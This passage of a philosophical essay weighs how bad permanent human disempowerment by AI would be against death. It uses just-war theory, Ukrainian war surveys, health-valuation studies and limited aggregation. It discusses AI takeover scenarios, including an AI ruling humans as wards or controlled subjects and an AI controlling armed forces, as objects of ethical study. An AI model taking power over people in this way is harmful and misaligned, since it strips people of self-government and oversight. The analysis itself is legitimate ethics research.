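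An obvious answer is that Kraft did not send an army. Steinhoff, in *Rodin on Self-Defense and the “Myth” of National Self-Defense*, points out that nobody thought East Germany could permissibly use force against its peaceful absorption by West Germany either. Rodin replies that if Kraft's agents had killed a security guard while breaking in to falsify documents, we could have used force to protect the guard, but Cadbury's independence would have added little or nothing to that permission. So we still need to know whether a country's independence adds anything to the permission to protect lives.

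Traditional theories of war treat the state as a kind of person, for whom losing sovereignty is like dying. Rodin and McMahan both reject this comparison. Many philosophers now prefer to explain national defence as individuals defending themselves and one another, which suits a claims-based view because it starts from what each person stands to lose. Rodin's argument is that this explanation fails when the conquest is bloodless:

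1. If national defence is only individual self-defence on a larger scale, the same moral limits apply to both.
2. Self-defence must be proportionate. For example, we may not kill someone to avoid a painful pinch, even if nothing else would prevent it.
3. People can survive a bloodless conquest by giving in, so what they lose by giving in is their political freedom and not their lives.
4. It is disproportionate to kill someone in order to keep one's political freedom.
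5. So it is disproportionate to kill the invaders.

The fourth step is the most disputed. *Dignity, Self-Respect, and Bloodless Invasions* (Bazargan-Forward 2018) supports it with a case in which a villain points a pistol at someone and threatens to shoot her if she votes. She could shoot him first, but killing him would probably be wrong when she could skip the election instead.

Rodin also argues that a war against a bloodless conquest tends to defeat its own purpose, because it kills many of the people it is supposed to protect. He accepts wars against genocide, where surrender would not save anyone.

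### Does the threat to kill make the difference?

Some replies rely on the invaders' willingness to kill anyone who resists. In *Against the Odds*, a discussion of Ukraine's war with Russia, Lang (2024) imagines a mugger who will kill his victim unless the victim hands over £50. The victim may not kill to keep £50, but he may push the mugger away. If he does, the mugger will try to kill him, and the victim may then kill in self-defence. Lang thinks that because the victim knows how the fight will go, he may kill the mugger at the start. Similarly, a country may use some force to protect its independence, and if the invaders would respond with deadly force, it may use deadly force too.

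Critics say the victim should hand over the money, since he knows resisting will lead to a death. Lang answers that a mugger should not be able to take away someone's right to resist just by being willing to kill. McMahan (2004), in *War as Self-Defense*, sets out a similar argument but is not sure it succeeds.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show how much political freedom is worth. It would also permit us to kill to protect £50, or anything else that people may protect with a shove, so it doesn't show that self-government matters more than those things.

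The same is true of a second reply, that invaders may not keep their word. Lang compares them to a stranger who moves into someone's house, promising to be a peaceful housemate but threatening to kill the owner if he objects. The owner has no reason to trust the stranger, and will find it harder to resist later. This is a good reason to fear a takeover by AI, especially a permanent one, because people would have to trust the AI's restraint forever. But they would fear death or enslavement, and the puzzle is about a conqueror who does leave people alive.

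Steinhoff argues that Rodin misunderstands self-defence law. Rodin says that people must retreat from an attacker if they can do so safely, which would seem to require a country to give in. But according to Steinhoff, most scholars of British law find no such duty, several American states do not impose one, and a basic principle of German law is that "Right need not yield to wrong". Police officers needn't retreat either. If armed robbers come for a man's coin collection and promise not to hurt anyone who cooperates, the police may stand in their way, and may shoot if the robbers attack them.

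Steinhoff is probably right about what the law permits, but hardly anyone thinks a coin collection is worth a human life. The police are permitted to shoot partly because of what the robbers are doing, and the value of the coins matters little. Steinhoff makes the same point about the mugger, who he says deserves less protection than a pickpocket after the same dollar because the mugger is willing to kill an innocent person for it.

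One part of Steinhoff's reply does concern freedom. A pickpocket takes only a dollar, but a mugger also controls what his victim does with her own body, which Steinhoff describes as temporary enslavement. If a minute of such control is a grave wrong, a lifetime of it must be much worse. This argument would apply to controlled subjects, whom an AI stops from travelling or organising. It would apply less clearly to comfortable wards, whose bodies and private lives the AI may leave alone.

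### Many small losses

McMahan's other replies concern what the conquered people lose. In one, he concedes that it may be disproportionate to kill even a single invader to protect one person's share in the "common life" of her country. But he argues that each soldier who resists is defending millions of people, and that killing some invaders may be proportionate to those people's combined losses.

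Bazargan-Forward describes a related argument that each soldier in an invading army shares responsibility for violating the rights of everyone in the country, because the soldiers' job is to help one another achieve the army's aims. Together, those violations might be enough to make each invader liable to be killed, meaning that he has lost his right not to be killed, so defenders would not wrong him by killing him.

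Lang points out that increasing the scale raises the number of people killed as well as the number whose independence is at stake. The death of one saboteur might be a small loss compared with the loss of a country's democracy, but a war kills far more people. According to the survey researchers discussed below, the war in Ukraine had killed about 80,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 12,000 civilians by the end of 2024. That is about one death for every 435 of Ukraine's roughly 40 million people, not counting Russian deaths.

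This reply depends on combining many people's losses, so someone who compares complaints strictly one pair at a time can't use it. If the reply is correct, defensive wars could be justified even when each citizen cares only moderately about self-government, because no one person's loss has to be large.

McMahan adds that giving in to one invader may encourage others. This gives defenders another reason to fight, but they would mostly be protecting other countries' self-government, so we would still need to know how much self-government matters.

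### Is political freedom a vital interest?

Another reply, which tells us more about the individual's complaint, is that losing political freedom is itself bad enough to justify killing to prevent it. Philosophers of war call the interests we may kill to protect "vital", and the standard examples are life and bodily integrity. But as McMahan notes, most people think we may also kill to prevent rape, torture, kidnapping, enslavement and unjust imprisonment, all of which a victim can survive. So step 4 can't rest on a general rule that only a threat to life justifies killing. McMahan thinks that taking part in collective self-determination may matter enough to people's well-being to count as a vital interest too, and cites the strength of nationalist movements as evidence of how deeply people care about it.

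That evidence is not decisive, because people have also fought over religious doctrines and royal successions, and we don't conclude that everyone on the losing side suffered something comparable to torture. McMahan's list is more helpful for judging particular kinds of conquest. Controlled subjects suffer something close to unjust imprisonment, so their complaint probably belongs on the list. The comfortable wards' loss is much less like any of the standard examples.

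Bazargan-Forward gives a more detailed argument for adding to the list of interests self-respect, the recognition that one matters as much as anyone else. A regime that makes people second-class citizens can lead them to see themselves as worthless, and then nothing they do seems worth doing. Bazargan-Forward argues that the permission to prevent this is "as stringent or nearly as stringent" as the permission to protect life and limb.

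Somebody might object that people can surrender and then resist peacefully over the following decades. Bazargan-Forward replies that by then many of them may have accepted their low position. In a 1944 survey taken just after the Bengal famine, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although other evidence suggested that the widows were at least as badly off. The economist Amartya Sen explained the difference by saying that the women had learned to discount their own needs. People like this may be fairly content, but Bazargan-Forward thinks they have still been harmed, because believing falsehoods about themselves has damaged their ability to reason and decide for themselves.

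This resembles the problem of the contented ward, and the answer has a similar weakness, because a ward might lose interest in politics without believing anything false about herself. Bazargan-Forward also finds it hard to weigh damaged reasoning against innocent lives, and aims only to show that the damage should count.

The argument doesn't cover every bloodless conquest either. Bazargan-Forward accepts that a conqueror might take away people's political rights without undermining their self-respect, and doesn't claim that this would justify war. An AI that treated the people it ruled courteously and equally might be such a conqueror. The case for resistance would be much clearer against a small group of humans who ruled through AI and regarded everyone else as inferior. So the argument on which the loss is closest to death applies best to the worst forms of disempowerment, and may not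 apply to the mildest.

Lang finds Bazargan-Forward's account plausible but is less confident about the result. He thinks it is clear that people may kill to prevent dismemberment but not to prevent the theft of a wallet. He finds it "hard to say" whether they may kill to prevent permanent political subjugation.

Other philosophers doubt that any account of what individuals lose can justify the wars that most people accept. Seth Lazar argues in *The Problem of Political Aggression* that if none can, we must either revise our views about national defence or find something worth fighting for that is at stake only in war. Emerton and Handfield (2014), in *Understanding the Political Defensive Privilege*, suggest that states are worth defending because their institutions do more than any others to meet their citizens' vital needs. On that view, a people would have less reason to fight an AI that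 met those needs just as well, although Emerton and Handfield also think a stable political community has some value beyond its identifiable benefits to each member. McMahan, too, accepts that some wrongs to a people are not just wrongs to its members. If part of the case for war depends on collective value, each person's complaint is weaker than the permission to fight would suggest.

### What Ukrainians were willing to pay

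Surveys in Ukraine provide some evidence of how people facing a real invasion weigh lives against independence. For *At any cost*, Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon (2024) asked 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022 to choose between pairs of strategies for the war. The strategies differed in how much territory and political autonomy Ukraine would keep, how many civilians and soldiers would die, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could estimate how much each influenced people's choices.

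Deaths influenced respondents' choices surprisingly little. Over the next three months, a strategy might involve 6,000 to 24,000 civilian deaths and as many military deaths. But respondents were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it would end with a Russian-controlled government instead of full autonomy, and 79 per cent rejected such a government when they could, whatever harm the alternative would involve. Deaths mattered much more to them when both strategies led to the same political and territorial result.

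The researchers repeated the survey between December 2024 and January 2025 with 2,580 people in unoccupied Ukraine (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon 2026, *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*). Half saw the original choices. The other half considered a whole year of war, with 40,000 to 160,000 military deaths and up to a 45 per cent risk of a nuclear strike. The two groups gave very similar answers.

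| | July 2022 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a Russian-controlled government when they could | 79% | 76–77% |
| Effect of a Russian-controlled government on choosing a strategy | −36 points | about −31 points |
| Effect of giving up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | about −12 points |

People had become more willing to give up territory or the chance of joining NATO and the European Union, but not to accept Russian control. Those most affected by the war were more willing than others to make concessions, although they were no more sensitive to the number of deaths.

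These results count against the idea that political independence is a minor interest, but they don't show that people value it as much as their lives. First, Russian control would not be bloodless. Russian soldiers had already killed civilians, and respondents may have expected a Russian-controlled government to kill more. Second, someone who gives the same answer whether 40,000 or 160,000 soldiers will die is probably not weighing independence against lives. She may think that giving in to an aggressor is morally wrong, regardless of how much she would lose by it herself.

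The risk to a typical respondent was also much smaller than the totals suggest. If 160,000 soldiers and 24,000 civilians died in a country of 40 million, about one person in 217 would die. Suppose someone cares only about her own prospects and accepts a probability *p* of dying in order to avoid some other loss. If death is a loss of *D*, she must think that the other loss is at least

*p* × *D*

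So an average Ukrainian could accept even these casualties if losing independence were only about 1/217 as bad for her as dying. The nuclear risk would raise that fraction, and soldiers face far more danger than average, but the choices are still compatible with valuing independence much less than life.

Steinhoff uses the same kind of reasoning to defend such wars. If an injection would save an unconscious patient's nose but carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing him, a good doctor would give it. If doctors gave it to 100,000 patients a year, about ten would die, yet each would have had good reason to accept the risk. Similarly, a government that goes to war exposes its citizens to a risk of death without condemning any particular one of them. This *ex ante* approach to complaints can justify some wars without adding up losses or treating freedom as equal to life. But it works only if the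 risk is fairly small for everyone, and the risk to a conscript at the front seldom is.

### Invaders and bystanders

Even if some of these replies succeed and it is permissible to kill to prevent a bloodless conquest, it doesn't follow that losing self-government is as bad as dying. The people it would be permissible to kill are invaders, who have a weaker complaint about being killed than innocent people do.

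In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan distinguishes two limits on defensive harm. Narrow proportionality limits what we may do to people who are liable to harm because they are responsible for an unjust threat. Wide proportionality limits what we may do to everyone else, such as civilians who live near a battlefield. We may kill a torturer if that is the only way to stop him, although McMahan considers death a greater harm than the torture. But it seems that we may not kill a bystander to save someone else from the same torture, even as a side effect. To justify harming a bystander, we normally have to prevent a substantially greater harm to other people.

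Suppose, with invented numbers, that death is a loss of 100 points and that we may kill a culpable attacker to prevent any loss above 20. If we may kill an invader, it follows only that the loss he threatens is above 20, and it could be 25 or 95. If we were also permitted to kill a bystander to preserve one other person's freedom, that person's loss of freedom would have to count for well over 100. Hardly anyone believes we may do that, and none of the replies to Rodin requires it.

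Wars kill bystanders, so anyone who thinks a people may fight a bloodless conquest must justify those deaths too. They could say that many people's lost freedom adds up to more than a smaller number of deaths, that each civilian faces only a modest risk, or, like Bazargan-Forward, that the conquest threatens something almost as important as life. Even Bazargan-Forward presumes that the threatened population must be fairly large. Lang thinks leaders should not choose a course that will predictably lead to mass slaughter unless they expect mass killing or enslavement anyway, which suggests he considers losing political independence less bad than either.

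Fighting a conquest can also become impermissible without its victims having any less to complain of. Many theorists of war hold that a country should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success, because its soldiers would die for nothing. Humans would probably have no such prospect against a superintelligent AI that already controlled the armed forces, so it might be wrong for their leaders to order an attack.

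When disempowerment is gradual, there may be no invader to resist. An official who buys an AI system to shorten hospital waiting lists is not like a soldier crossing a border, even if thousands of decisions like hers eventually leave people powerless.

A policymaker who must choose between preventing disempowerment and saving lives is in a different position from a defending soldier. Suppose she can fund either safeguards against an AI takeover or treatment for patients who will otherwise die. Unlike an invader, the patients have threatened nobody, so they have not weakened their claims. She would be letting them die rather than killing them, which is usually easier to justify, so the safeguards need not meet the very demanding standard for killing bystanders. But she can't justify the patients' deaths merely by showing that it would be permissible to kill an invader for the same freedom.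 She would have to show that the people she protects have claims strong enough, separately or together, to compete with an innocent person's claim to life.

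## Is permanent disempowerment as bad for a person as death?

To know whether a claim against disempowerment can compete with a claim to life, we need to know why death is bad for the person who dies. A woman who dies instantly in her sleep feels no pain, yet most of us think she has lost an enormous amount.

### Death as the loss of a good future

The usual explanation of why death is bad for the person who dies is that it takes away the good life they would otherwise have had. This deprivation account comes from a 1970 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. It relies on the idea that something can be bad for us because of what it prevents, even if it causes no suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives the example of someone who is unconscious during a joyous occasion. He feels nothing unpleasant, but he misses the joy.

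We measure how bad a death is for a person by comparing the total well-being in her life if she dies now with the total if she does not. Suppose Hilda dies painlessly at 25. If she would otherwise have had 25 happy years and then five years of suffering, dying was bad for her, because the happy years outweigh the suffering. If she would have had 25 miserable years and then five tolerable ones, dying was good for her. Some futures are therefore worse for a person than death, and a cruel enough form of disempowerment could be one of them.

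The result depends on what would have happened otherwise. McMahan's *Death and the Value of Life* (1988) also explains the badness of death by the future goods it removes, and discusses the problem of deaths with more than one sufficient cause. If a man shoots a woman an hour before a bomb would have killed her, comparing her death with the one the bomb would have caused suggests that he took only an hour from her. Disempowerment raises the same problem. If a rival country would build a dangerous AI within a year anyway, a government that permits one now takes only a year of freedom from its citizens. They lose their whole future as free people, but on this comparison they have only a small complaint against their own government. The examples below assume that the policymaker's choice determines what happens.

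### One scale for death and disempowerment

Disempowerment can also take away a better future, so we can measure it on the same scale as death. Let 1 be the value of a year of excellent life and 0 the value of a year that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. All the numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the method. If a person would otherwise have *T* more years at quality *a*, death costs her

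*T* × *a*

If AI leaves her alive for the same number of years at quality *q*, she loses

*T* × (*a* − *q*)

As a share of what she would lose by dying, this is 1 − *q*/*a*, whatever her age.

Take a thirty-year-old who has 50 years ahead of her at a quality of 0.8. Death would cost her 40 units.

| Quality of disempowered life | Value of 50 years | Loss | Share of the loss from death | Who might live like this |
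|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | None (a gain of 5) | 0% | A comfortable ward who enjoys her life |
| 0.5 | 25 | 15 | 37.5% | A ward who has lost everything she worked for, or a subject of restrained human rulers |
| 0.2 | 10 | 30 | 75% | A controlled subject or a marginal survivor |
| −0.1 | −5 | 45 | 112.5% | A subject of cruel human rulers, or a controlled subject whom the security service singles out |

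The last column is a matter of judgement. A hedonist might put a comfortable ward at 0.9, while someone who thinks autonomy and achievement are a large part of a good life might put her nearer 0.5. People ruled by a few humans could be in any row, depending on their rulers. Marginal survivors might also die younger. If one lived only 20 more years at 0.2, she would have 4 units left and lose 36, which is 90 per cent of what she would lose by dying.

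A ward at 0.9 has lost nothing only if the policymaker's best alternative would have given her 0.8. If he could have chosen an equally rich future in which people kept control and she lived at 0.95, she has a real but small complaint. She has lost 2.5 units, about 5 per cent of the 47.5 she would have lost by dying in that future.

AI might also lengthen people's lives. A ward who lived 80 more years at 0.5 would have 40 units, as many as in the thirty-year-old's original future. But if people would have had the same medicine while keeping control, she would otherwise have had 80 years at 0.8, or 64 units. She has then lost 24 units, the same 37.5 per cent as before.

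The comparison is more awkward between people of different ages. A seventy-five-year-old man with ten years left at 0.8 loses 8 units by dying, while the thirty-year-old loses 15 by living at 0.5. By this measure, a policymaker who could protect only one of them should spare her a mediocre life rather than save him from death. Many of us can accept that her death would be worse than his, for instance when a hospital has one liver to transplant, but it is much harder to accept that he should die so that she can live better.

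### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, much as Voorhoeve thinks about claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a version by Matthew Adler that compares claims. In this version, the strength of a person's claim may depend on how much difference an outcome makes to her, how well off she is to begin with, or both.

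We can represent the extra weight with a function of well-being that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. An increase from 1 unit to 4 then counts as much as one from 4 to 9. But we still have to decide what makes someone worse off. Prioritarians usually look at well-being over a whole life. Others have considered shorter periods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* lists several papers on this by Dennis McKerlie.

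Suppose the young woman and the old man have both lived at 0.8 so far, so she has had 24 units and he has had 60. Over her whole life, she would have 64 units if nothing went wrong, 49 if she were disempowered at 0.5, and 24 if she died. He would have 68 if he lived and 60 if he died. If we count only the time ahead, she would have 40, 25 or 0 units in those three cases, and he would have 8 if he lived and 0 if he died.

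| | No extra weight | Square root, whole life | Square root, time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her death at 30 | 40 | 3.10 | 6.32 |
| Her disempowerment at 0.5 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| His death at 75 | 8 | 0.50 | 2.83 |
| Her disempowerment as a share of her death | 37.5% | 32% | 21% |

On both methods, her disempowerment now looks less serious compared with her own death, because dying would leave her with even less. The methods give different results when we compare her disempowerment with the old man's death. Her disempowerment counts for twice as much if we consider whole lives, since he has already had a long life and she has not. But if we consider only the time ahead, his death counts for more than twice as much, because he would have nothing left and she would still have 25 units.

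One reason to look only at the present and future is that a woman in agony today has an urgent claim to painkillers even if she had a wonderful youth. But looking at whole lives seems more suitable here, because both losses last for the rest of a life and it would be odd to ignore the 45 extra years the old man has already enjoyed. Many people will still find the result hard to accept.

The result also depends on how much extra weight the worse off get. In another of Nagel's examples, a family must choose between the city, where a sick child could get treatment, and a suburb that would be better for a healthy child. Derek Parfit gave the sick child a well-being of 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb, and the healthy child 20 and 25. The suburb still comes out better under the square root, so anyone who thinks the family should choose the city must give the worse off more weight than that.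 One function that does so is −1/*w*, where *w* is a person's well-being. When this function is applied to whole lives, the badness of the young woman's disempowerment falls to about 18 per cent of the badness of her death. A strict prioritarian will therefore think disempowerment is much less serious than death for anyone whose disempowered life would still be worth living.

### Does it matter that death ends the person?

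Someone might object that death is different in kind from any other loss because the dead can no longer do or receive anything. A disempowered woman can still make friends, learn to enjoy other things and tell people what she thinks of her rulers, and she could be compensated if anyone ever wanted to do so.

The numbers already include most of these advantages, since friendship and enjoyment are part of what makes a year worth living. Counting them again as special features of death would exaggerate the difference. Permanence also removes the chance of regaining control, an advantage survivors usually have.

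But the scale seems to leave something out. Suppose a woman's remaining years would be worth exactly 0. On the deprivation account, she would lose nothing by dying, yet if she wants to live, she surely has a complaint against anyone who lets her be killed. Similarly, a thirty-year-old living at 0.3 under a dictator would lose only 15 units by dying, compared with 40 for someone living at 0.8. Giving extra weight to the worse off narrows the gap. If we apply a square root to whole-life well-being, her death counts for about 61 per cent as much as the other person's, up from 37.5 per cent. Most people would want to close the gap completely, because they think the two have equal claims to rescue. If that is right, a claim to life depends partly on being a person who wants to go on living, however good her remaining years would be.

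The fact that a dead person no longer exists can also support the opposite conclusion. A ward is worse off on particular days, but it is hard to name a day on which a dead woman is worse off. If a loss must happen to someone at some time, even comfortable wardship might be worse for a person than a painless death. Few people will believe this, and there are good replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we need not find a time at which death makes someone worse off. It may always have been true that her life contained less good than it would have if she had lived longer. She also exists when the policymaker makes the decision, so on a claims-based view there is somebody who can object.

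The finality of death is a reason to think it is somewhat worse than we would conclude from the numbers alone, especially for people whose lives are already hard.

### Complaints that have no place on the scale

The other main objection is that the scale measures only well-being and leaves out freedom and equal standing. Sienicki and Sienicki measure human agency separately, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective influence). A comfortable ward could have a quality of life of 0.9 and agency of almost 0. On the republican view, a slave whose kind master doubled his rations would live better but have just as strong a complaint about having a master. That complaint therefore can't be about how well his life is going.

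This seems right but incomplete. A policymaker with a limited budget still has to compare the slave's complaint with a dying patient's, and she cannot decide what to do just by knowing that the two complaints are different in kind.

Most people would probably choose fifty years as a comfortable ward of AI over immediate death, which suggests that death is the greater loss. But people's preferences do not always match the strength of their complaints. A shopkeeper might prefer losing £100 to a thief over losing £1,000 of trade to an honest competitor, yet she has a stronger complaint about the theft. Similarly, a ward who is very glad to be alive may still have a serious objection to how she came to be ruled.

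The comparison with theft would make wardship worse than death only if death were like honest competition. But an AI that kills a woman without her agreement has exercised complete power over her, and it ends her share in self-government as well as her life. So anyone who counts the loss of freedom separately should count it in both cases. One difference is that a survivor's subjection and inferior rank last as long as she lives, whereas a woman who is killed is no longer subject to anyone. Someone could think that fifty years of this is worse than death even when life is otherwise pleasant. People have said so about themselves, and a claims-based view should take them seriously, but the judgment is much less convincing when made on behalf of a ward who disagrees.

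### How seriously ill people compare their lives with death

Researchers have asked people whether some lives are worse than death, though the questions have nearly always been about illness. Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, a doctor at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues surveyed 180 inpatients. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, the patients were at least 60 years old and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. They rated a list of conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

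*Worse than death?...Dependence* (Albert 2016) reports that more than 60 per cent of respondents rated incontinence, being unable to leave their bed and relying on a ventilator as no better than death. A majority said the same of needing care from others all the time. But fewer than 15 per cent said so of being housebound, using a wheelchair or having constant moderate pain.

The rating for constant care is weak evidence that people would rather die than depend on an AI, because needing a nurse to wash and feed you is very unlike having an AI run your country. Of the conditions in the survey, being housebound is probably the closest to life as a controlled subject, and most patients thought it better than death.

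Rubin's own account, CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, gives further reasons for caution. People who consider a single feature of a life tend to forget the rest of it. Most of the patients were not in the conditions they rated, and people are poor at predicting how they would feel. They may also adapt to things they once thought unbearable. None of the patients had a medical record limiting life-sustaining treatment, so their ratings were not decisions to refuse it. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* adds that people who call a condition worse than death may not mean they would rather be dead.

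Adaptation can greatly reduce the estimated loss. Suppose the thirty-year-old expects each year of a disempowered life to be worth 0.2, but after two years at that level she adapts, and the other 48 are worth 0.5 each. She loses 15.6 units, about half the 30 she expected to lose. Whether we should use the lower figure depends on how she adapted, because an AI might have engineered her contentment.

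### Health states with values below zero

Health economists make more exact comparisons with a method called the time trade-off. They ask people how many years of life they would give up to avoid an illness. If someone considers ten years with the illness as good as six in full health, living with it has a value of 0.6. Full health has a value of 1, being dead has a value of 0, and conditions that seem worse than death have negative values.

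Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) used this method in interviews with 1,200 UK adults for *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. The EQ-5D-5L is a standard health questionnaire with five levels of severity for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The study's plain-language summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, gives the worst possible state a value of −0.567, so a year in that state cancels out more than half a year of full health.

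So the public does recognise lives that are worse than death, which supports the idea behind the bottom row of the first table. The share of health states valued below zero, meaning worse than death, depends a great deal on the method. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, an earlier study of 996 people that produced values for England, put only 5.1 per cent of states below zero, with a lowest value of −0.285, compared with over a third in the older set it was meant to replace. The share also depends on the context given in the question. In *Does context matter?*, British respondents' answers put 12.2 per cent of states below zero when the question gave no context, and 24.6 per cent when it described a patient with three months to live and limited support. NICE, the public body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, also cites research from other countries in which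 such values changed substantially over time.

A more basic limitation of these values is that the questionnaire has no questions about power. A comfortable ward who was healthy, cheerful and able to go about her usual day would get a perfect score of 1. A controlled subject would score badly only if fear made her anxious or the restrictions disrupted her usual activities. The values therefore don't measure the worth of governing oneself, though they do roughly measure how people regard great pain and depression, which some controlled subjects and marginal survivors might suffer.

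### People who choose to die

Evidence from assisted dying seems more relevant, because it concerns actual choices and the people who make them often mention autonomy. Oregon lets doctors prescribe lethal medication to adults with an illness that will kill them within six months. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 400 people died after taking it in 2025, at a median age of 76. Doctors reported that 89 per cent of them were concerned about losing autonomy, 89 per cent about being less able to do things that made life enjoyable, 65 per cent about losing dignity, and 37 per cent about pain or the prospect of it.

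All 400 were already dying, so their example doesn't show that most people would rather die than lose their autonomy. Someone with six months left at a quality of 0.2 gives up only 0.1 units by dying now, while our thirty-year-old would give up 10 by refusing a disempowered life of the same quality. A person could sensibly choose death in the first case and life in the second.

The people who used the law were also a small and unusual group, accounting for about 1 per cent of deaths in Oregon that year. The categories overlap, so we can't tell whether losing autonomy alone would have been enough. The autonomy they feared losing was presumably control over their own bodies and daily lives, since they could still vote. Of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025, 100 never took the medication and died of other causes. Having the choice may have mattered more to some of them than using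 it, which is some evidence that people value control even at the end of life.

Healthier people also value independence highly. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* describes an experiment in which 333 volunteers at a Dutch fair for people over 50 chose between imaginary treatments for a life-threatening disease. Most valued keeping their independence over living longer, and extra life made a treatment more attractive only when it amounted to two years. But their average age was 70 and they were considering a few more years of life, not fifty, so younger people might choose differently.

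### Red or dead

During the Cold War crisis over Berlin, Gallup asked people in Britain nearly the same question, whether they would rather be "Red than dead". Time reported that 31 per cent would rather be Red, 21 per cent preferred nuclear war to Communist subjugation, and the other 48 per cent refused to answer. Only 3 per cent of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war, so most of those who chose war can't have had much hope of living through it.

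About three-fifths of those who gave an answer therefore preferred subjection. But the question is a poor measure of what each person would lose. A nuclear war would have killed respondents' families as well, which gave them a reason to choose subjection apart from saving their own lives. Others may have chosen war out of defiance, much as some Ukrainians may have rejected Russian control on principle. Time called the question loaded. And Communist rule in Britain might have ended one day, so the poll did not ask about permanent subjection.

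None of this evidence comes from people who were healthy, comfortable and permanently powerless. It does show that people's judgements vary widely, and that a sizeable minority may sincerely regard losing control as worse than death. It doesn't support the idea that most people would judge a comfortable but powerless life that way.

### Who has the strongest complaint?

Disempowerment is probably much less bad than death for most comfortable wards. It could be almost as bad as death for controlled subjects and marginal survivors, and worse than death for people with cruel rulers. These are judgements about the scenarios, based on an invented scale, and someone who greatly values freedom for its own sake will rate the harm higher in every case.

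Young people who are free now and would become controlled subjects have the most to complain of. A ten-year-old who would otherwise live 70 more years at 0.8 would lose 42 units by living them at 0.2, which is more than the thirty-year-old would lose by dying. Among comfortable wards, the campaigner for a constitution has one of the strongest complaints, while an elderly man who has never cared about politics has very little to complain of.

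Some people would be better off if AI disempowered humanity. Suppose a sixty-year-old has a year to live, and the only thing that could save her is an AI that will also disempower everyone. It would cure her and give her 30 more years at a well-being level of 0.5. She has a strong complaint about her well-being if the policymaker forbids the AI, but none if he permits it.

People who already live under dictators could gain or lose from disempowerment. Suppose a thirty-year-old has 50 years ahead of her at 0.3, with a one-in-five chance that the regime will fall halfway through and her life will rise to 0.8. Her expected future is worth 17.5 units. If she becomes a comfortable ward at 0.5, she gains 7.5. If the AI keeps her exactly as she is but makes her position permanent, she loses only the hope of change, which is worth 2.5 units, or about 14 per cent of what she would lose by dying. If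 she becomes a controlled subject at 0.2, she loses 7.5 units, or about 43 per cent.

Losing a slim hope may not be a loss at all. Being a genius would improve most people's lives, but hardly anyone thinks that not being one harms them. Nagel suggests that lacking a good is a misfortune only if the good was possible enough. A one-in-five chance of freedom probably meets that condition, while a one-in-a-million chance may not.

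The dictator's subject could still object to having an AI ruler who does not answer to her. But unless one of the policymaker's other options would have set her free, he could reply that she would have had a ruler who didn't answer to her anyway.

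## Can many disempowerment claims outweigh a claim to be saved from death?

Suppose the world's governments must decide together whether to halt AI development, and they know what will follow from each choice. If they halt it, a million people who are already ill will die because they lack medicines that AI would have produced. If they let it continue, the patients will recover, but AI will permanently disempower 8 billion people. Real choices involve risk, which weakens some claims and can change which is the strongest, but how the number of claims matters is easier to see when the outcomes are certain.

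### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a version of limited aggregation called Aggregate Relevant Claims. The paper is about health care, but we can apply its five steps to any loss of well-being:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. People's claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
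3. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if, and only if, it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, counting each in proportion to its strength.

These steps explain why saving enough people from being permanently bedridden can matter more than saving one life, although preventing any number of very minor harms cannot. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 63.9 per cent thought enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a life but no number of headaches could. Another 31.2 per cent would save the life in either case, and 4.9 per cent thought enough headaches could outweigh a life. Voorhoeve accepts that the respondents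 were not typical of the public, and probably not of philosophers either.

A dispute in Oregon in 1990 gives this view some further support. Officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, by cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged that capping teeth came ahead of treating fatal appendicitis. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks people simply felt compassion for those who would die, but Voorhoeve replies that compassion helps justify the view.

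Voorhoeve considers only harms that arise naturally. If governments let AI development continue, they would help cause the harm to the 8 billion, whereas if they halted it, they would only fail to prevent deaths from disease. Many people think causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it, so treating this as a choice about whom to help probably favours the patients.

### Working through the numbers

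Suppose a claim to be saved from death has strength 1 and a claim to be saved from disempowerment has strength 0.375, the figure for a thirty-year-old whose quality of life falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If disempowerment is relevant to death, the weaker claims can be added together, and it takes three of them to outweigh one claim to be saved from death. The claims of all 8 billion people add up to 3 billion, 3,000 times the patients' total. The governments should then halt AI even if a billion people would die without the medicines.

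If disempowerment falls just below the threshold for relevance, the 8 billion claims have no weight, and the governments should continue even to save a single patient.

More generally, suppose that *N* people face disempowerment of strength *s*, that *M* people face death, and that *r* is the lowest strength relevant to death. The governments should halt AI if

*s* ≥ *r* and *N* × *s* > *M*

With 8 billion people on one side, the second condition is easy to satisfy, so the answer depends almost entirely on the first. Voorhoeve gives no figure for *r*. Someone who put it at 0.37 would halt AI, while someone who agreed on nearly everything else but put it at 0.38 would continue.

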